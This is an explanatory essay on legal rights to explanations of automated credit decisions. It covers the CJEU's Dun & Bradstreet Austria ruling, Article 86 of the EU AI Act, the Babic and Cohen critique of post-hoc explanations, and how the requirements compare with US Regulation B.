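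The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what a company has to provide.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court decided that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at her score. The agency gave her no further information, but the City Council of Vienna refused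 to enforce the decision, so she went back to court.

A statement that all factors count equally can be true and still tell a customer almost nothing about why she failed. Suppose a score is the average of four values, and one customer gets 80 for age, 70 for sex, 75 for household and 15 for address. Her average is 60, and the pass mark is 65. All four values count equally, but she failed because of her address. If her address had been worth 40, she would have passed with a score of about 66.

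An expert for the Vienna court recommended that the agency disclose much more. The agency would give CK the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. It would also give her a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the agency's account.

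A company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The description must therefore be intelligible to her as well as faithful to what was "actually applied". An algorithm on its own is not intelligible enough, and neither is a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, according to Mondaq. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells people how far different data would have changed the result.

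This is more than Regulation B requires. An American lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without explaining it, but those words probably would not show a European customer how the company had used her data.

A short explanation is easier to understand than the expert's list but harder to check. The Vienna court wanted CK to be able to check that the agency's account was accurate and consistent. If a company claims that the information includes trade secrets, it must give them to a court or a data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. That body could also compare the explanation with the formula, although the task the Court gave it was to balance the two sides' interests.

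### When a person makes the final decision

The GDPR provision is aimed at decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (2024) also covers decisions that a person, such as a loan officer, makes based on an AI system's output. It applies to most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

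The word "clear" requires the explanation to be intelligible. The article does not mention accuracy, but it implies that the explanation must also be faithful, because an account that misstated the system's role would not explain that role. The explanation must be faithful to the decision procedure as a whole, so if a loan officer overruled the model, a description of the model's reasoning would be irrelevant. The article does not clearly require the organisation to explain how the model weighed each feature.

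Under the Act as adopted, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems. Since the article depends on which systems count as high-risk, anyone relying on it should check the current text of the Act.

### Are these explanations insincere by design?

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that post-hoc explanations often have very little value for lawmakers who want transparency. They call the methods that produce them "insincere-by-design" because these methods look for a reason after the model has decided. The reason may have played no part in the decision, and another method might have found a different one. Babic and Cohen conclude that these explanations often can't help people plan, reveal the actual reasons for a decision, or show whether anyone deserves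 blame for it.

In a sympathetic 2025 review for Jotwell, Nicholson Price explains why they think better software would not solve the problem. Their reason, like Rudin's, is that an explanation simpler than the model has to differ from it somewhere. Price adds that refused applicants may compare their explanations, find that they describe different rules, and lose trust in the system.

Like Rudin, Babic and Cohen prefer models that people can read, but they accept that these will sometimes be less accurate. They would rather have lawmakers openly acknowledge this loss of accuracy than pretend that explanations remove it.

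The best reply is that a notice only has to make a few claims about the model, and a small claim about a complex system can be exactly true. The lender in the four-factor example can state that correcting the applicant's use of credit would reduce her predicted risk from 82% to 8%. One run of the model confirms this, whether the lender found the claim with a post-hoc method or by guessing. The CFPB took a similar position in a footnote to its 2022 circular. It acknowledged that some lenders use post-hoc methods, but said they must be able to validate the results, and warned that this may be impossible for some models.

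This reply does not stop a lender from picking the true claims that are hardest to contest, a danger that Shanklin and colleagues also mention. Readable models have the same problem, since a lender using the four-factor model would still have to decide which two reasons to give. But anyone with access to a readable model can see what the lender left out. For black boxes, regulators could require lenders to fix the reference profile and the rule for selecting reasons before seeing any applications.

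Babic and Cohen's point about blame is harder to answer, but it applies to readable models too. A scorecard that gives points for postcodes shows exactly how they affect the score, but not why the lender included them. Since July 2026, an American applicant who challenges such a factor under Regulation B has needed evidence of the lender's intentions. She is more likely to find it in the lender's emails and development records than in any explanation of the model.
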